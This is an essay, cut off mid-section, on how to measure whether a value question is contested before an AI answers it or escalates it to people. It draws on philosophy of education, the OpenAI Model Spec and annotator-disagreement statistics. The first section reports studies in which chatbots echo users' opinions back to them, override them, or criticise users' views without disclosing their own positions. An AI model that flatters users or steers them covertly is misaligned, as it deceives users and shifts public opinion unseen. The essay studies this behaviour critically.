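# Measuring how contested a value question is before an AI settles it

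## Why an AI would need to know whether a value question is contested

A value question is a question about what is right, good, fair or permitted, which facts alone do not answer. Examples include whether euthanasia should be legal and whether to report a colleague's mistake. People now ask such questions of chatbots built on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to produce replies in ordinary language. Some AI systems also act on value questions that nobody has stated. For example, software that ranks patients for treatment has to weigh patients' claims against each other, whether or not its makers intended it to.

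One proposal for such systems is that the AI settles the value questions on which there is no serious dispute and escalates the contested ones, which means sending them to a human reviewer or some collective body. A question is contested here if people dispute it in a way that gives a reason not to let one party, such as an AI, settle it alone. The proposal is useless without some way to tell which questions are contested, and this is the escalation problem. An AI that escalates too much wastes people's time, and one that escalates too little deprives them of a say.

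### One answer, very many people

A human adviser with strong opinions reaches perhaps a few hundred people, and other advisers nearby probably have different opinions. A popular chatbot has hundreds of millions of users. If its answers on abortion lean one way, they lean that way for everyone who asks, and no rival adviser offsets them. The lean then affects people much as a policy would, but without a legislature's approval. Users will hardly notice it, since each sees only their own conversation.

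*Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, November 2026) tested how far models lean in practice. It put 220 questions to six models: 50 each on public policy, moral dilemmas, social etiquette and software engineering, and 20 on how far to trust AI. Each question came with two opposing one-sentence answers. The researchers first had each model choose between the answers six times and treated its usual choice as its own position. Then, in fresh conversations, they asked the same model to argue for one side, to help a user think through a question someone had asked them, or to advise a user who had to make the decision themselves. In the last two kinds of conversation, the user stated a leaning, sometimes toward one answer and sometimes toward the other.

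Two other language models scored each reply from −4 to +4, with positive scores meaning that the reply supported the tested model's own choice. For each question, a is the score for the reply to the user who leans toward that choice, and b is the score for the reply to the user who leans against it. The average, (a + b)/2, measures the influence of the model's own position, and half the difference, (a − b)/2, measures the influence of the user's. Grok 4.6 answered "No" to both users when asked whether governments should cancel student debt and scored +4 each time, which gives 4 for its own influence and 0 for the user's. A model that fully backed whatever the user leaned toward would score +4 and −4, which gives 0 for its own influence and 4 for the user's.

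When the request was to argue a side, all six models argued either side at almost full strength, so all of them can set their own position aside. They came apart when the user wanted help thinking. On the public-policy questions the averages were these:

| Model | Pull of the model's own position | Pull of the user's position | Replies with no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3% |
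| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 88% |

Ministral, Qwen and GPT mostly repeated users' own opinions back to them with better arguments. Grok often overrode users' opinions. Sonnet and Muse usually declined to reach a verdict, but seemingly for different reasons. When forced to choose on the same questions, Muse took a strong position on 73% of them and Sonnet on 4%. Every model's own position had more than four times as much influence on moral dilemmas as on policy questions.

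Users had little chance of seeing any of this. Across all topics, 46% of replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly when the user leaned against the model's choice, compared with 16% when the user leaned towards it. Of the critical replies, 85% never mentioned that the model had a position. A model that follows the user can still have a position to disclose. Ministral followed users' political leanings almost perfectly, yet a simple classifier could identify which side Ministral itself would pick from its internal activations, with an accuracy of 0.88 against a baseline of 0.53.

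These numbers have several limitations. Language models did all the scoring, and nobody has yet checked their scale against human labels. Each set-up used a single English template. A "position" here is what a model picks under pressure, which may not be a belief. The study measured replies, so it doesn't show how many users changed their minds. In the earlier research that Pradhan and colleagues review, some experiments found that a chatbot's advice sways people who know it comes from a chatbot, but another found almost no effect from ordinary conversation. The study still seems to establish that developers have settled on at least three incompatible ways to treat contested questions, perhaps without meaning to.

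A lean matters more when the user treats the answer as final. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for that kind of deference in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. A language model screened the conversations and rated the relevant ones on several measures, including how far the user handed moral judgments over to the AI. Severe cases, in which the user did so systematically, made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. At a hundred million conversations a day, the volume the researchers assume for a large chatbot, that is at least 10,000 severe cases a day. In the moderate and severe cases, users nearly always asked for the verdict outright, with questions like "am I wrong", and they seldom pushed back on the reply. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with signs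 of such deference or related problems drew more approval than average, so user satisfaction is unlikely to correct the pattern.

Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed case of a user adopting a judgment at odds with their own values, but their method could detect one only if the user said so in the same conversation, so the finding is only weakly reassuring. A more important limit for escalation is that most of the verdicts concerned partners, relatives and the user's own conduct, and fewer concerned public figures and institutions. Someone who asks a chatbot whether her boyfriend is manipulative may not defer to it on abortion law. The study is good evidence that some people let an AI settle value questions for them, but weaker evidence that they do so on questions that divide the public.

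### Rules that already presuppose an answer

Pradhan's team could pick questions that they already took to be contested. A deployed system has to recognise contested questions as they arrive, and developers write their rules on the assumption that it can. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the public document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave, is the clearest example. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI told its models to answer factual questions from the best evidence. On moral questions such as the legality of euthanasia, they were to describe laws, norms and cultural perspectives and generally take no stance. On genocide or slavery, they were to state clearly that these are wrong. Where there is "no moral ambiguity or valid opposing perspective", they were to answer directly, so a model asked whether tall people should be allowed to play sports would break the rule if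 it called the question complex.

Someone or something must sort questions into these groups before any of the instructions can apply. OpenAI gave examples, listing taxes on the wealthy and affirmative action among the questions that call for balance, but no procedure for sorting other questions. It did tell models to give each view attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". These two measures can conflict, because a view may have many adherents and weak grounds, or few adherents and strong grounds. For this reason, some philosophers hold that a question is controversial only if people can hold each of the opposing answers without going against reason.

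OpenAI replaced that version on 29 October 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, presents a text reorganised around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. In the Taiwanese news report *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*, 林 (2026) writes that objectivity remains a default: users and developers may explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model should not adopt one by guessing what the user would like. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. He quotes a new passage in which OpenAI warns that a model which privately decides "what future society should choose" undermines human agency. A model would struggle to follow that warning without some idea of which choices society has yet to make.

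OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that intelligence alone does not determine how to trade one value off against another, although it can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where there are objective criteria of success. Philosophers who believe that moral questions have correct answers may still think a clever enough model would work them out. But they would have to explain what the model should do in the meantime, while the people who must live with its answers disagree and cannot check them.

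### Value, factual and mixed questions

Evidence can in principle answer a factual question, such as whether the Earth is flat. Even when people dispute a factual question bitterly, their disagreement is not a reason to put it to a vote, though it may be a reason to consult an expert.

Many practical questions combine factual questions with value questions. Whether childhood vaccination should be compulsory, for example, depends on how well the vaccines work, how often they cause harm and how much compulsion raises uptake, which are factual questions. It also depends on how far the state may override parents to protect other people's children, which is a value question. Two people may both answer "no" for different reasons, one because they think vaccines are dangerous and the other because they object to compulsion, even though they think vaccines are excellent. A count of yes and no answers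 does not separate these reasons. An AI could correct the first person's factual beliefs and still have good reason to leave the second person's objection for humans to decide.

Four test questions will serve to try out the signals:

- Should abortion be legal? This is the standard case of a value question that divides people who have thought hard about it.
- Was slavery wrong? This too is a value question, and almost nobody now disputes the answer, so being a value question cannot be enough to make a question contested. A count among American voters in 1850 would have come out very differently, and would have left out the enslaved.
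- Should childhood vaccination be compulsory? Here the question is mixed, and some of the opposition rests on factual error.
- Should a patient's criminal record count in allocating a kidney? Most people have probably never considered it. They can produce an answer if asked, but the answer may be a minute old. There is a factual strand as well, if somebody argues that a record predicts how well a transplant will last, and a value strand about whether past wrongdoing should weaken a claim to treatment.

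### Turning a split into a number

The obvious way to measure contestedness is to collect answers and see how evenly they divide. Researchers often summarise the division with entropy, a number that is zero when all answers agree and highest when they spread evenly over the options. For a question with two answers, where a share p of people give one answer and 1 − p give the other, the entropy in bits is

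H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

The term log₂ p is the power to which 2 must be raised to give p, so log₂ 0.5 is −1. An even split gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 bit, the maximum for two answers. A split of 80 to 20 gives 0.8 × 0.322 + 0.2 × 2.322, about 0.72 bits. A split of 97 to 3 gives 0.97 × 0.044 + 0.03 × 5.059, about 0.19 bits.

The entropy scale is nearly flat in the middle, where a 60/40 split still scores 0.97, and steep toward the ends. A developer who escalated everything above half a bit would escalate any split more even than about 89 to 11. Entropy also doesn't show which side is larger or how many people answered, so four out of five scores 0.72, the same as 80,000 out of 100,000.

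### One count, several causes

The harder problem is what the count leaves out. Suppose 80 of 100 responses favor compulsory vaccination and 20 oppose it. Here are four ways that could happen.

1. Everyone read the question, understood it and meant the answer. Eighty people favour compulsion and twenty oppose it.
2. Sixty people read the question, and all of them favour compulsion. The other forty clicked at random to get through the task, and their answers fell twenty each way.
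3. All 100 favour compulsion for healthy children. Twenty of them took the question to include children whose doctors advise against the vaccine, and so answered no.
4. Eighty real people answered, all in favour. One person running twenty fake accounts supplied the rest.

The entropy is 0.72 bits whether the split comes from honest disagreement, careless answers, a misread question or fake participants. Only honest disagreement gives a reason to escalate, and even then one may ask how well the opponents' view would stand up to scrutiny. In the other three cases, every real person who considered the intended question agrees. Collecting more responses of the same kind would not help, because a million answers with the same proportion of random clicking or fakery would split the same way. Telling the cases apart requires other information, such as the reasons people give, whether they answer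 the same way a week later, or who is behind the accounts.

Four signals might supply the count or stand in for it. Disagreement among annotators, the people developers pay or recruit to label texts and judge cases, shows how far a small group diverges on the same item. Opinion polls put a question to a sample chosen to represent a whole population. Automatic controversy detection uses software to estimate whether people are arguing over a topic, based on texts or on online behaviour such as repeatedly reversing edits to an encyclopedia article. Simulated public opinion replaces poll respondents with a language model, which researchers instruct to answer as people of a given age, income or political party would.

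## When a disagreement is reasonable

A schoolteacher faces a smaller version of the chatbot's problem. Pupils tend to believe their teachers and have little choice about who teaches them, and their parents disagree about what they should hear. Philosophers of education have argued for decades about which questions teachers should treat as controversial. In directive teaching, the teacher tries to persuade pupils that a claim is true or false. In nondirective teaching, the teacher explains the rival views without trying to persuade pupils of any of them. Most people would want a teacher to be directive about the shape of the Earth and nondirective about abortion. Some people dispute both, so the difference must depend on something other than whether a dispute exists.

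### Three criteria for an open question

On the behavioural criterion, a question is controversial if many people disagree about it. Charles Bailey defended a version of this in 1971, and few philosophers have followed him. Bertucio (2016), in *Alasdair MacIntyre and Contemporary Capacity for the Epistemic Criterion*, mentions a 2014 assignment that required Californian eighth-graders to examine whether the Holocaust happened or was invented for political and financial gain. Because Holocaust deniers exist, Bailey's criterion would permit the assignment.

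Petrovic (2016), in *On the Nature of Controversy as Pedagogy*, asks how many people would have to disagree for a question to count as contested. It is hard to see a threshold that would exclude deniers, because they are not always few. In the teachers' magazine *Kappan*, Journell notes that in 2016 about 30% of Americans believed that Barack Obama was born in Kenya. His birth certificate answers that question, yet a 70 to 30 split has an entropy of 0.88 bits, close to the maximum of 1 bit.

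Robert Dearden objected in "Controversial Issues and the Curriculum" (1981) that children argue about capital cities and spellings without making either controversial. According to Anders and Shudak's *Criteria for Controversy* (2016), Michael Hand grants that the capital city is controversial among the children but denies that this shows how a teacher should treat it. He adds that the criterion also excludes some questions that it would be bizarre to teach as settled, because they are so remote from people's concerns that hardly anyone disputes them. The kidney question is probably one of these.

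Under the epistemic criterion Dearden proposed, a question is controversial if people can hold contrary views on it "without those views being contrary to reason". By reason he meant the public knowledge, standards of criticism and methods of checking that people have developed by a given time. An open question can therefore become settled as these develop. For example, people could once reasonably disagree about the far side of the Moon, but on many points they no longer can.

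Under the political criterion, a moral question is open if the public values of a liberal democratic state do not settle it. These are values such as freedom, equality and fair cooperation, which citizens are supposed to share whatever else they believe. Equality settles whether a shop may turn customers away because of their race, but not whether God exists or whether divorce is a sin, so a state school should not take a side on those last two questions. Tillson (2023) sets out a serious argument for this criterion in *On Deciding the Aims and Content of Public Schooling* before attacking it. Matthew Clayton and David Stevens argue that because taxpayers must fund state schools and the law governs what those schools teach, education policy should be acceptable to every citizen willing to treat the others as free and equal. Otherwise some people have to pay for the promotion of ideals they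 reject.

Hand's main objection to the political criterion is that it confuses teaching with coercion. The line between public and private values marks what the state may force on people, whereas a teacher who endorses a moral view is giving advice. The study guide *Reading Task Controversial Issue* (2026) gives the example that the state should not dictate anyone's diet, but schools may recommend vegetables. Hand also doubts that a school should promote whatever moral outlook its society currently favours. Anders and Shudak add the example of divorce, which they say once violated public values, then became truly controversial, and is now acceptable. The political criterion also has problems with factual questions. Bezalel, in *Of Conspiracy and Controversy*, argues from case studies that neither it nor the behavioural criterion can guide teachers on conspiracy theories, and that for these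 the epistemic criterion is necessary but not sufficient.

The distinction between advice and coercion applies only partly to AI. A chatbot user can ignore a recommendation, but software that ranks patients for transplants affects them whether or not they accept its ranking. Clayton and Stevens's concern about imposing contested ideals therefore still mostly applies to systems that act.

### Hand's argument and its weak steps

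Dearden had warned that the behavioural criterion leads to relativism, in which truth becomes whatever some group believes. Hand thought the warning needed a premise about what education is for. In "What Should We Teach as Controversial?" (2008) he supplied one, and the argument he built on it goes roughly like this:

1. The central aim of education is to make pupils able and inclined to think and act rationally.
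2. Teachers serve this aim by presenting the evidence and arguments for a claim, helping pupils assess them, and encouraging pupils to accept the claim if, and only if, the case for it is good enough.
3. A teacher who stays neutral on a question that the evidence settles, because people disagree about it, gives pupils the message that consensus is what justifies belief.
4. A teacher who endorses an answer when the evidence is weak or ambiguous encourages pupils to believe things on inadequate grounds.
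5. So teachers should be directive where only one answer is consistent with reason, and nondirective where more than one is.

Tillson (2017) explains in *When to Teach for Belief* how steps 3 and 4 differ. Step 3 by itself forbids a teacher to promote the belief that the Earth is 6,000 years old, because decisive evidence shows that it is not. Hand needs step 4 to also forbid her to promote a religious belief on which the evidence is inconclusive.

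Bryan Warnick and D. Spencer Smith object to step 3 with the example of a mathematics teacher who sets a problem and keeps the answer to herself. Her pupils correctly conclude that she wants them to work it out, not that there is no answer. Tillson accepts the objection. He thinks a teacher who leaves pupils with a plainly false belief has let them down, but he does not think her silence necessarily damages their rationality.

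Tillson's own objection is to step 4. Hand had argued elsewhere that teachers must use non-rational means to pass on a belief that is not known to be true, unless pupils regard them as authorities on the subject. But Hand also says that reasonable people draw different conclusions about religion from the same ambiguous evidence. If a believer reached her view through a reasonable reading of the evidence, she can explain that reading to a pupil and may convince the pupil by rational means.

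I think both objections succeed against the argument — which leaves open whether its conclusion is true.

Tillson defends the conclusion on different grounds, for what he calls momentous propositions, where being wrong has serious consequences. Suppose only doctors knew that smoking causes cancer, and a smoker with lung cancer asked his doctor why nobody had told him. "You never asked" would be a disgraceful reply. When the stakes are high, people who know the answer have a moral duty to share it, and for the same reason they must not present a merely arguable claim as known. This tempered defence does not depend on any theory of how pupils interpret a teacher's silence. It also suits AI better than Hand's version, because a chatbot's maker can accept it without believing that the product exists to make users rational.

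In *The Controversy Over Controversies* (2014), Warnick and Smith ask for more flexibility. They recommend "soft-directive" teaching, in which the teacher states the position she finds most reasonable, gives her reasons and invites the class to look for mistakes. Hand answers that there is no third category, since a teacher either intends to persuade or does not, and that he never objected to teachers disclosing their views. Tillson finds this distinction too simple, since two teachers could behave identically and differ only in what they intend. He also objects that a teacher who uses the soft-directive style for everything will present the claim that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs in the same tone as the claim that dinosaurs existed, and pupils will not learn that the second is much more certain.

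A chatbot could easily adopt the soft-directive style. That would end the concealment that Pradhan and colleagues found, in which models criticised users' positions without mentioning their own, but the chatbot would still need a basis for deciding how much confidence to express.

### Values, fairness and the particular classroom

In *Revisited*, Hand (2026) surveys the objections to his earlier article and defends the epistemic criterion against one he calls the "value worry". That name could refer to at least two doubts, one of which is whether reason can settle any value question. If it cannot, no answer to a value question is contrary to reason, and the criterion makes every value question open, including whether slavery is wrong.

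In *Symposium on Michael Hand's A Theory of Moral Education*, Hand divides moral standards into those with a sound justification, those on which reasonable people disagree, and those without justification. His 2018 book places basic prohibitions, such as those against killing and stealing, in the justified group, because people with limited sympathy for one another, roughly equal power and slightly too few resources could hardly live together without them. That seems a decent argument against murder. It is less obviously an argument against slavery, because slave-owning societies held together for centuries and the enslaved did not have roughly equal power. Treating the wrongness of slavery as settled probably requires a further premise about the equal standing of persons.

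The other doubt is whether rationality should outrank everything else that schools value. In *What is a controversial issue?* (2012), Trevor Cooling raises it on behalf of religious believers. Hand had dismissed moral arguments based on scriptural authority as unreasonable. Cooling thinks Hand expects too much of reason and neglects fairness to people who live by such arguments. He proposes a diversity criterion, under which a question is open when there is significant disagreement on it between communities that take reason-giving seriously and are committed to living together peacefully.

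Hand replied that pupils taught on this basis would get a distorted idea of how much evidence a belief needs. Tillson, siding with Hand, calls peaceful coexistence a "startlingly undemanding" standard. Cooling answered in *The Epistemic Criterion* (2014) that Hand had misunderstood his aim. Their dispute matters for escalation because fairness is a reason to consult people regardless of how good their arguments are. A religious minority may deserve a hearing on a rule about burial even if its scriptural case would persuade nobody else. But that reason concerns who has to live with the decision, and it seems clearer to record it separately than to overrate the minority's argument.

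Sætra (2019), in *Teaching Controversial Issues*, rejects the search for a criterion. He argues that no single criterion should hold across contexts, that philosophers can't prescribe one in advance, and that teachers can't deduce what to do from one. Instead, the situation should guide them. Journell takes a milder position on climate change. A science teacher may treat human-caused warming as settled while a civics teacher has a class debate it, because legislators still do. This is partly because the two teachers are asking different questions. "Is the planet warming because of us?" and "How should a legislature handle citizens who deny it?" need not have the same status. Still, anyone building an instrument should take Sætra's point seriously, because a single score for a topic will often mislead if there is no record of the question asked or the purpose of asking.

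### Why competent people disagree about values

The epistemic criterion assumes that two people can reach contrary answers without either having reasoned badly. Some philosophers doubt this, including Tillson, who argues in a 2023 article that someone who realises that a body of evidence fits two conclusions equally well should be agnostic between them. On that view, strictly speaking, two people with the same evidence cannot both reasonably hold opposite beliefs, and an open question would be one on which nobody is entitled to much confidence.

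John Rawls offered an explanation of reasonable disagreement in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He listed several sources of it, which he called the burdens of judgment:

- The evidence may be complex and conflicting.
- People who agree on which considerations matter may weigh them differently.
- Concepts are vague, so people must use judgment in hard cases.
- People assess evidence and values in the light of their whole lives, and in a modern society those lives differ greatly.
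- There are often different kinds of moral consideration on both sides, which are hard to compare.
- No society has room for every value, so people must choose among things they cherish.

Rawls's "burdens of judgment" are the causes of disagreement that remain when everyone reasons competently and in good faith. He left out prejudice, ignorance and self-interest, which also cause disagreement, because they are failures of reasoning.

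The fourth burden is a partial reply to the argument for agnosticism. A nurse who has worked in a neonatal ward and a woman who has needed an abortion may have read the same articles, but their experiences give them different evidence, which neither can fully share with the other. The second burden is harder to use as a reply. If two people share all their evidence and differ only in how they weigh a foetus's life against a woman's freedom, Tillson could still ask why either should be confident. But agnosticism is little help to a legislature, because it must have some law on abortion.

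Rawls's list is more useful for explaining reasonable disagreement than for identifying it. A slaveholder in 1850 could have attributed his disagreement with abolitionists to complicated evidence, a different upbringing and a different weighting of property against liberty. Someone still has to judge whether those were the real sources of his view.

### The four test questions

Here is how the three criteria apply to the questions about abortion, slavery, vaccination and kidneys:

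| Question | Behavioural | Epistemic | Political |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should abortion be legal? | Open | Open | Unclear |
| Was slavery wrong? | Settled now, open among American voters in 1850 | Settled now, unclear for 1850 | Settled |
| Should childhood vaccination be compulsory? | Open | Settled on safety, open on compulsion | Partly settled |
| Should a criminal record count in allocating a kidney? | Hardly any dispute to count | Probably open | Probably settled against |

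Anders and Shudak judge abortion to be an open question by the epistemic criterion, because people reach opposing positions through reasoning. The verdict on the political criterion depends on what "public values" means. If it means what a constitution currently protects, the American answer changed in 2022, when the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, although the moral arguments had not changed. If it means freedom and equality in the abstract, those values do not determine whether a foetus counts as an equal. Rawls wrote in a footnote that any reasonable balance of the relevant political values would give women a right to abortion in the first three months. He later explained that he had meant this as an opinion rather than an argument.

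Whether slavery counts as an open question depends on the date. Journell describes the right to enslave as an open question for many Americans until the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in 1865. If reason means the standards a society has developed so far, as Dearden held, then slavery may well have been open in 1850 under the epistemic criterion. Bertucio objects that a definition like this leaves no way to say that an age reasoned badly about morals. Calling the defenders of slavery unreasonable even then means judging them by standards that many of their contemporaries did not accept. A few people did accept those standards, so a small minority's view can be important despite the minority's size.

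Vaccination shows why it is better to judge people's reasons than to count their answers. Opposition is a reason to treat the question as open if it rests on an objection to compulsion itself, but not if it rests on the belief that vaccines cause autism. Clayton and Stevens can say that citizens owe it to one another not to endanger children by leaving them unvaccinated, and that a state may teach the facts that bear on such duties. But the duty does not by itself determine whether the state should fine parents, exclude unvaccinated children from school or rely on persuasion.

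The criteria diverge most on whether a criminal record should affect who gets a kidney. There is almost no public disagreement about this, so an AI could decide it under the behavioural criterion. The question looks open under the epistemic criterion, because one can argue that medicine should ignore desert or that a person who has gravely harmed others has a weaker claim on a scarce organ. Under the political criterion, equal citizenship probably rules out using the record as an extra punishment. A developer who relied only on counts of public disagreement would miss this question.

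### Judging reasons without taking a side

The behavioural criterion is easy to measure in principle. It requires a population, a question, a way of collecting answers and a threshold. To measure the epistemic criterion, one would have to find the best case for each answer, remove the factual errors, check that the conclusion follows, and then judge whether reasonable people could still disagree. Most of this is ordinary intellectual work that people on both sides could accept, but the final judgment is difficult.

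Anders and Shudak try to let experts determine whether a disagreement is reasonable. On their "theoretic criterion", a question is controversial if the authorities in the relevant fields cannot agree. Tillson also relies on expert consensus, since teachers cannot check most of the evidence themselves. This approach again counts opinions, but among better-informed people, which is an improvement for vaccine safety. For abortion, the difficulty becomes choosing the experts. Obstetricians, moral philosophers and theologians would give different distributions of answers, and deciding how many of each to include would require some view of which considerations matter. Expertise also helps identify illegitimate scientific dissent, but a value question may have no equivalent body of specialists.

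In 1998, ten years before Hand's article, David Archard had already raised the underlying difficulty that sincere and careful people may dispute endlessly whether a reason is good or bad. Hand replied that conscientious reasoners are not normally confused, and that they have reached agreement on important questions in most areas of life, including which moral reasons are good. Bertucio finds this hard to reconcile with public debate about abortion, euthanasia or torture, where much of the disagreement is about which moral reasons are good. Drawing on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, he argues that the parties start from premises that cannot be judged by a common standard. If so, people who call a view unreasonable are only stating their own premises, and the epistemic criterion reduces to the behavioural one, with the majority or the loudest group deciding what counts as reason. Petrovic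 likewise thinks that Hand needs to explain where the standards of reason come from.

Bertucio's conclusion is too strong. MacIntyre's picture fits some disputes, but many bad moral arguments fail by standards that their own supporters accept, for instance because they depend on a false statistic or on a principle that the speaker drops in the next case. We can reject those arguments without choosing between rival moral systems. Bertucio does seem to be right about the remaining disputes. Tillson gives an example. Hand thinks the evidence about God is indeterminate, so he wants schools to teach religion nondirectively. Clayton thinks the evidence tells against God. If Clayton adopted Hand's criterion and kept his own estimate of the evidence, he would have to conclude that schools should teach against theism. They would reach different results from the same criterion because they disagree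 about the evidence.

Same-sex marriage has produced a similar split. Anders and Shudak list it among the issues that are open on the epistemic criterion, while Journell argues that teachers can use the epistemic, political and "politically authentic" criteria to present it as settled. (The last makes an issue open if it has traction in real politics, for example on ballots or in legislatures.) Bertucio cites research by Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy, who found that some teachers wanted to treat the question as closed because they saw opposition as morally equivalent to racism. An opponent of same-sex marriage would see closing the question as taking a side in the dispute. *Against directive teaching in the moral CoI*, a reply to Hand, objects that his theory overlooks the many kinds of moral controversy that come up in classroom discussion, and warns teachers not to endorse any particular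 justification.

Calling a question open is more neutral than calling it closed, which takes a side. Someone can think abortion is wrong and still grant that the other side has reasoned well. But calling a question open contradicts people who think the answer is plain. An abolitionist would not have agreed that reasonable people could differ about slavery, and some opponents of abortion today deny that reasonable people can differ about it.

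Dearden admitted that serious and mature people may disagree about whether a question is controversial, and wondered whether voting or experts could settle it. He took comfort in the fact that, for many controversial questions, nobody disputes that they are controversial. That remark suggests a practical test. Researchers could ask people who favour each answer to grade the best case for the other. If both groups find the opposing case competent, that is evidence of reasonable disagreement, and the researchers have not had to rule on the question themselves. If one or both groups refuse to call it competent, the result is ambiguous, because people may refuse out of hostility as well as good judgment. The choice of graders also matters. White American voters in 1850 might have granted one another's good faith over slavery, but a panel drawn from them would have included no enslaved people.

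## Disagreement among annotators

Companies that build AI systems pay many annotators to mark comments as toxic or harmless, pick the better of two chatbot replies, or say whether an action is acceptable. They train and test their systems on the results. Several people often judge the same item, so a developer may be able to use their disagreement to measure how contested a question is without collecting new data. But annotators disagree for many reasons, several of which have nothing to do with values.

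### How teams collect labels and score agreement

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams. They describe four stages of annotation. First, a team designs the task, which includes choosing the texts and writing the instructions. Second, it recruits and trains annotators and collects their labels. Third, it checks label quality, usually by measuring how far the annotators agree. Fourth, it either repairs the data or settles on final labels, often by keeping only the majority's answer, which removes the record of disagreement.

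Raw agreement is misleading because people sometimes agree by luck. Agreement coefficients correct for this. The simplest is Cohen's kappa, for two annotators:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Cohen's kappa is (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), where Pₒ is the share of items on which two annotators agree and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each answered at random but kept to their usual frequencies. Suppose both annotators answer "acceptable" 90% of the time. Chance alone gives 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If they agree on 88% of items, kappa is 0.06 / 0.18, or 0.33. If each had used the two answers equally often, chance agreement would be 0.5 and the same 88% would give a kappa of 0.76. Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and it can handle missing labels and partial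 matches. All three equal 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

These coefficients describe a whole dataset, so they are a poor guide to any one question in it. A kappa of 0.4 can come from mild disagreement on every item or sharp disagreement on a few. Harvey and colleagues add that researchers have published at least 22 such measures and have not settled on a threshold for a good score. Teams can also raise the score by changing the annotation task. One interviewee, who was coding trial transcripts for gender stereotypes, had annotators judge longer passages because they would agree more often, but could then no longer count how many times a lawyer repeated a remark. A high score also doesn't show that the labels are right, since annotators can make the same mistake.

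### From noise to information

Researchers long treated disagreement among annotators as error. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a statistical model in which every item has one hidden true label and annotators differ only because some are less reliable than others. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) traces how the field moved away from this view. Critics pointed out that some texts have more than one defensible reading, and that majority voting discards the views of small groups. Many researchers now keep every individual label and train software to predict the spread of answers.

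There is some evidence that the spread of annotators' answers carries information. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) had annotators decide whether 1,482 tweets about COVID and immigration left part of their argument unstated. Agreement was low (alpha = 0.516), close to that of similar datasets. In preliminary experiments, models trained on the proportions of votes could outperform models trained on the majority's answer, and they gained most on the tweets that had divided the annotators most. This pattern would be unlikely if the annotators had disagreed at random.

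Harvey and colleagues cite research showing that managers often treat all low-agreement labels as mistakes and reject many annotators' work without paying them. An annotator who expects this has a reason to give the answer she thinks the others will give, which would keep her disagreement out of the data.

### Why annotators disagree

If five annotators split three to two on whether a patient's criminal record should count in kidney allocation, there are at least four possible explanations.

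- **A slip.** Someone was tired or clicked the wrong button.
- **An unclear task.** The instructions did not say whether a conviction for shoplifting at eighteen counts as a criminal record. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives a simpler case: in "Berlin decided", one annotator may label Berlin a place and another an organisation, if nobody has told them which to choose.
- **Missing context.** The item did not mention whether the offence has any bearing on the patient's health. In the same way, nobody can tell whether a slur is hate speech without knowing whether the speaker belongs to the group it targets.
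- **Different values.** The annotators understood the same question in the same way and disagree about whether past wrongdoing weakens a claim to treatment.

Only the last cause is a reason to escalate. Harvey and colleagues list much the same causes and add the annotator's identity. A label may look sensible but be worthless for learning what people think because a crowdworker had a language model write it.

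Few studies have measured how common each cause is. Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026), in *ToxiREX*, collected Reddit comments in six languages. Three annotators per language answered a series of questions about each comment, such as whether it might be toxic, whom it was about and what it implied. On the toxicity question, Fleiss's kappa averaged 0.42. For 47 of the English comments, the annotators then went back over their answers, saw what the others had chosen and classified each disagreement by its cause:

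| Category | What the annotators concluded | Share of comments, depending on the question |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Somebody had made a mistake | 2–21% |
| Orthogonal | The answers differed, but all were correct | 0–34% |
| Subjective | They read the comment differently and accepted each other's reading as valid | 0–19% |
| Disjunct | No other category fitted, usually because one annotator rejected another's reading | 0–9% |

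A fifth category, "conditional", covers disagreements that follow from an earlier one, and the researchers left these out of the percentages. Before any correction, the annotators had given different answers on 18% to 66% of comments, depending on the question. They attributed at most 19% to a difference of perspective alone on any question. Disagreement about a single comment can also have several causes. When the researchers compared the annotators' complete statements about a comment instead of single answers, all three matched on 4% of comments, and differences of perspective contributed to the disagreement on at least 36%.

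These shares come from a small and favourable sample. The researchers chose comments on which the annotators already agreed about the basic questions, and the annotators classified their own disagreements, which probably made them generous to one another. The classification has no category for missing context, partly because the annotators could see the surrounding thread. The disagreements were about what a comment meant, and two people who agree on what a comment implies about refugees can still disagree about whether it is true or fair. The study is good evidence that a raw count of differing answers overstates real disagreement, but its percentages would not apply to a question like the one about kidneys.

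The distinction between "subjective" and "disjunct" is still useful. It depends on whether people on one side can recognise the other side's answer as competent. This is close to the test of reasonable disagreement suggested earlier, in which supporters of each answer grade the best case for the other.

### How NUTMEG separates groups from careless answers

Going back over every disagreement by hand takes too long for large datasets, so researchers have tried to separate the causes statistically. MACE, a method from 2013, estimates each item's one true label and each annotator's reliability together. It has no way to represent two groups that sincerely hold different views. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, changed that assumption. Their model treats labels as if they arose like this:

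1. Every item has one correct label for each subgroup of annotators, such as men and women or different age groups. Before any data come in, all labels are equally likely.
2. Each annotator has a competence θ, which is the chance that she answers any given item with care.
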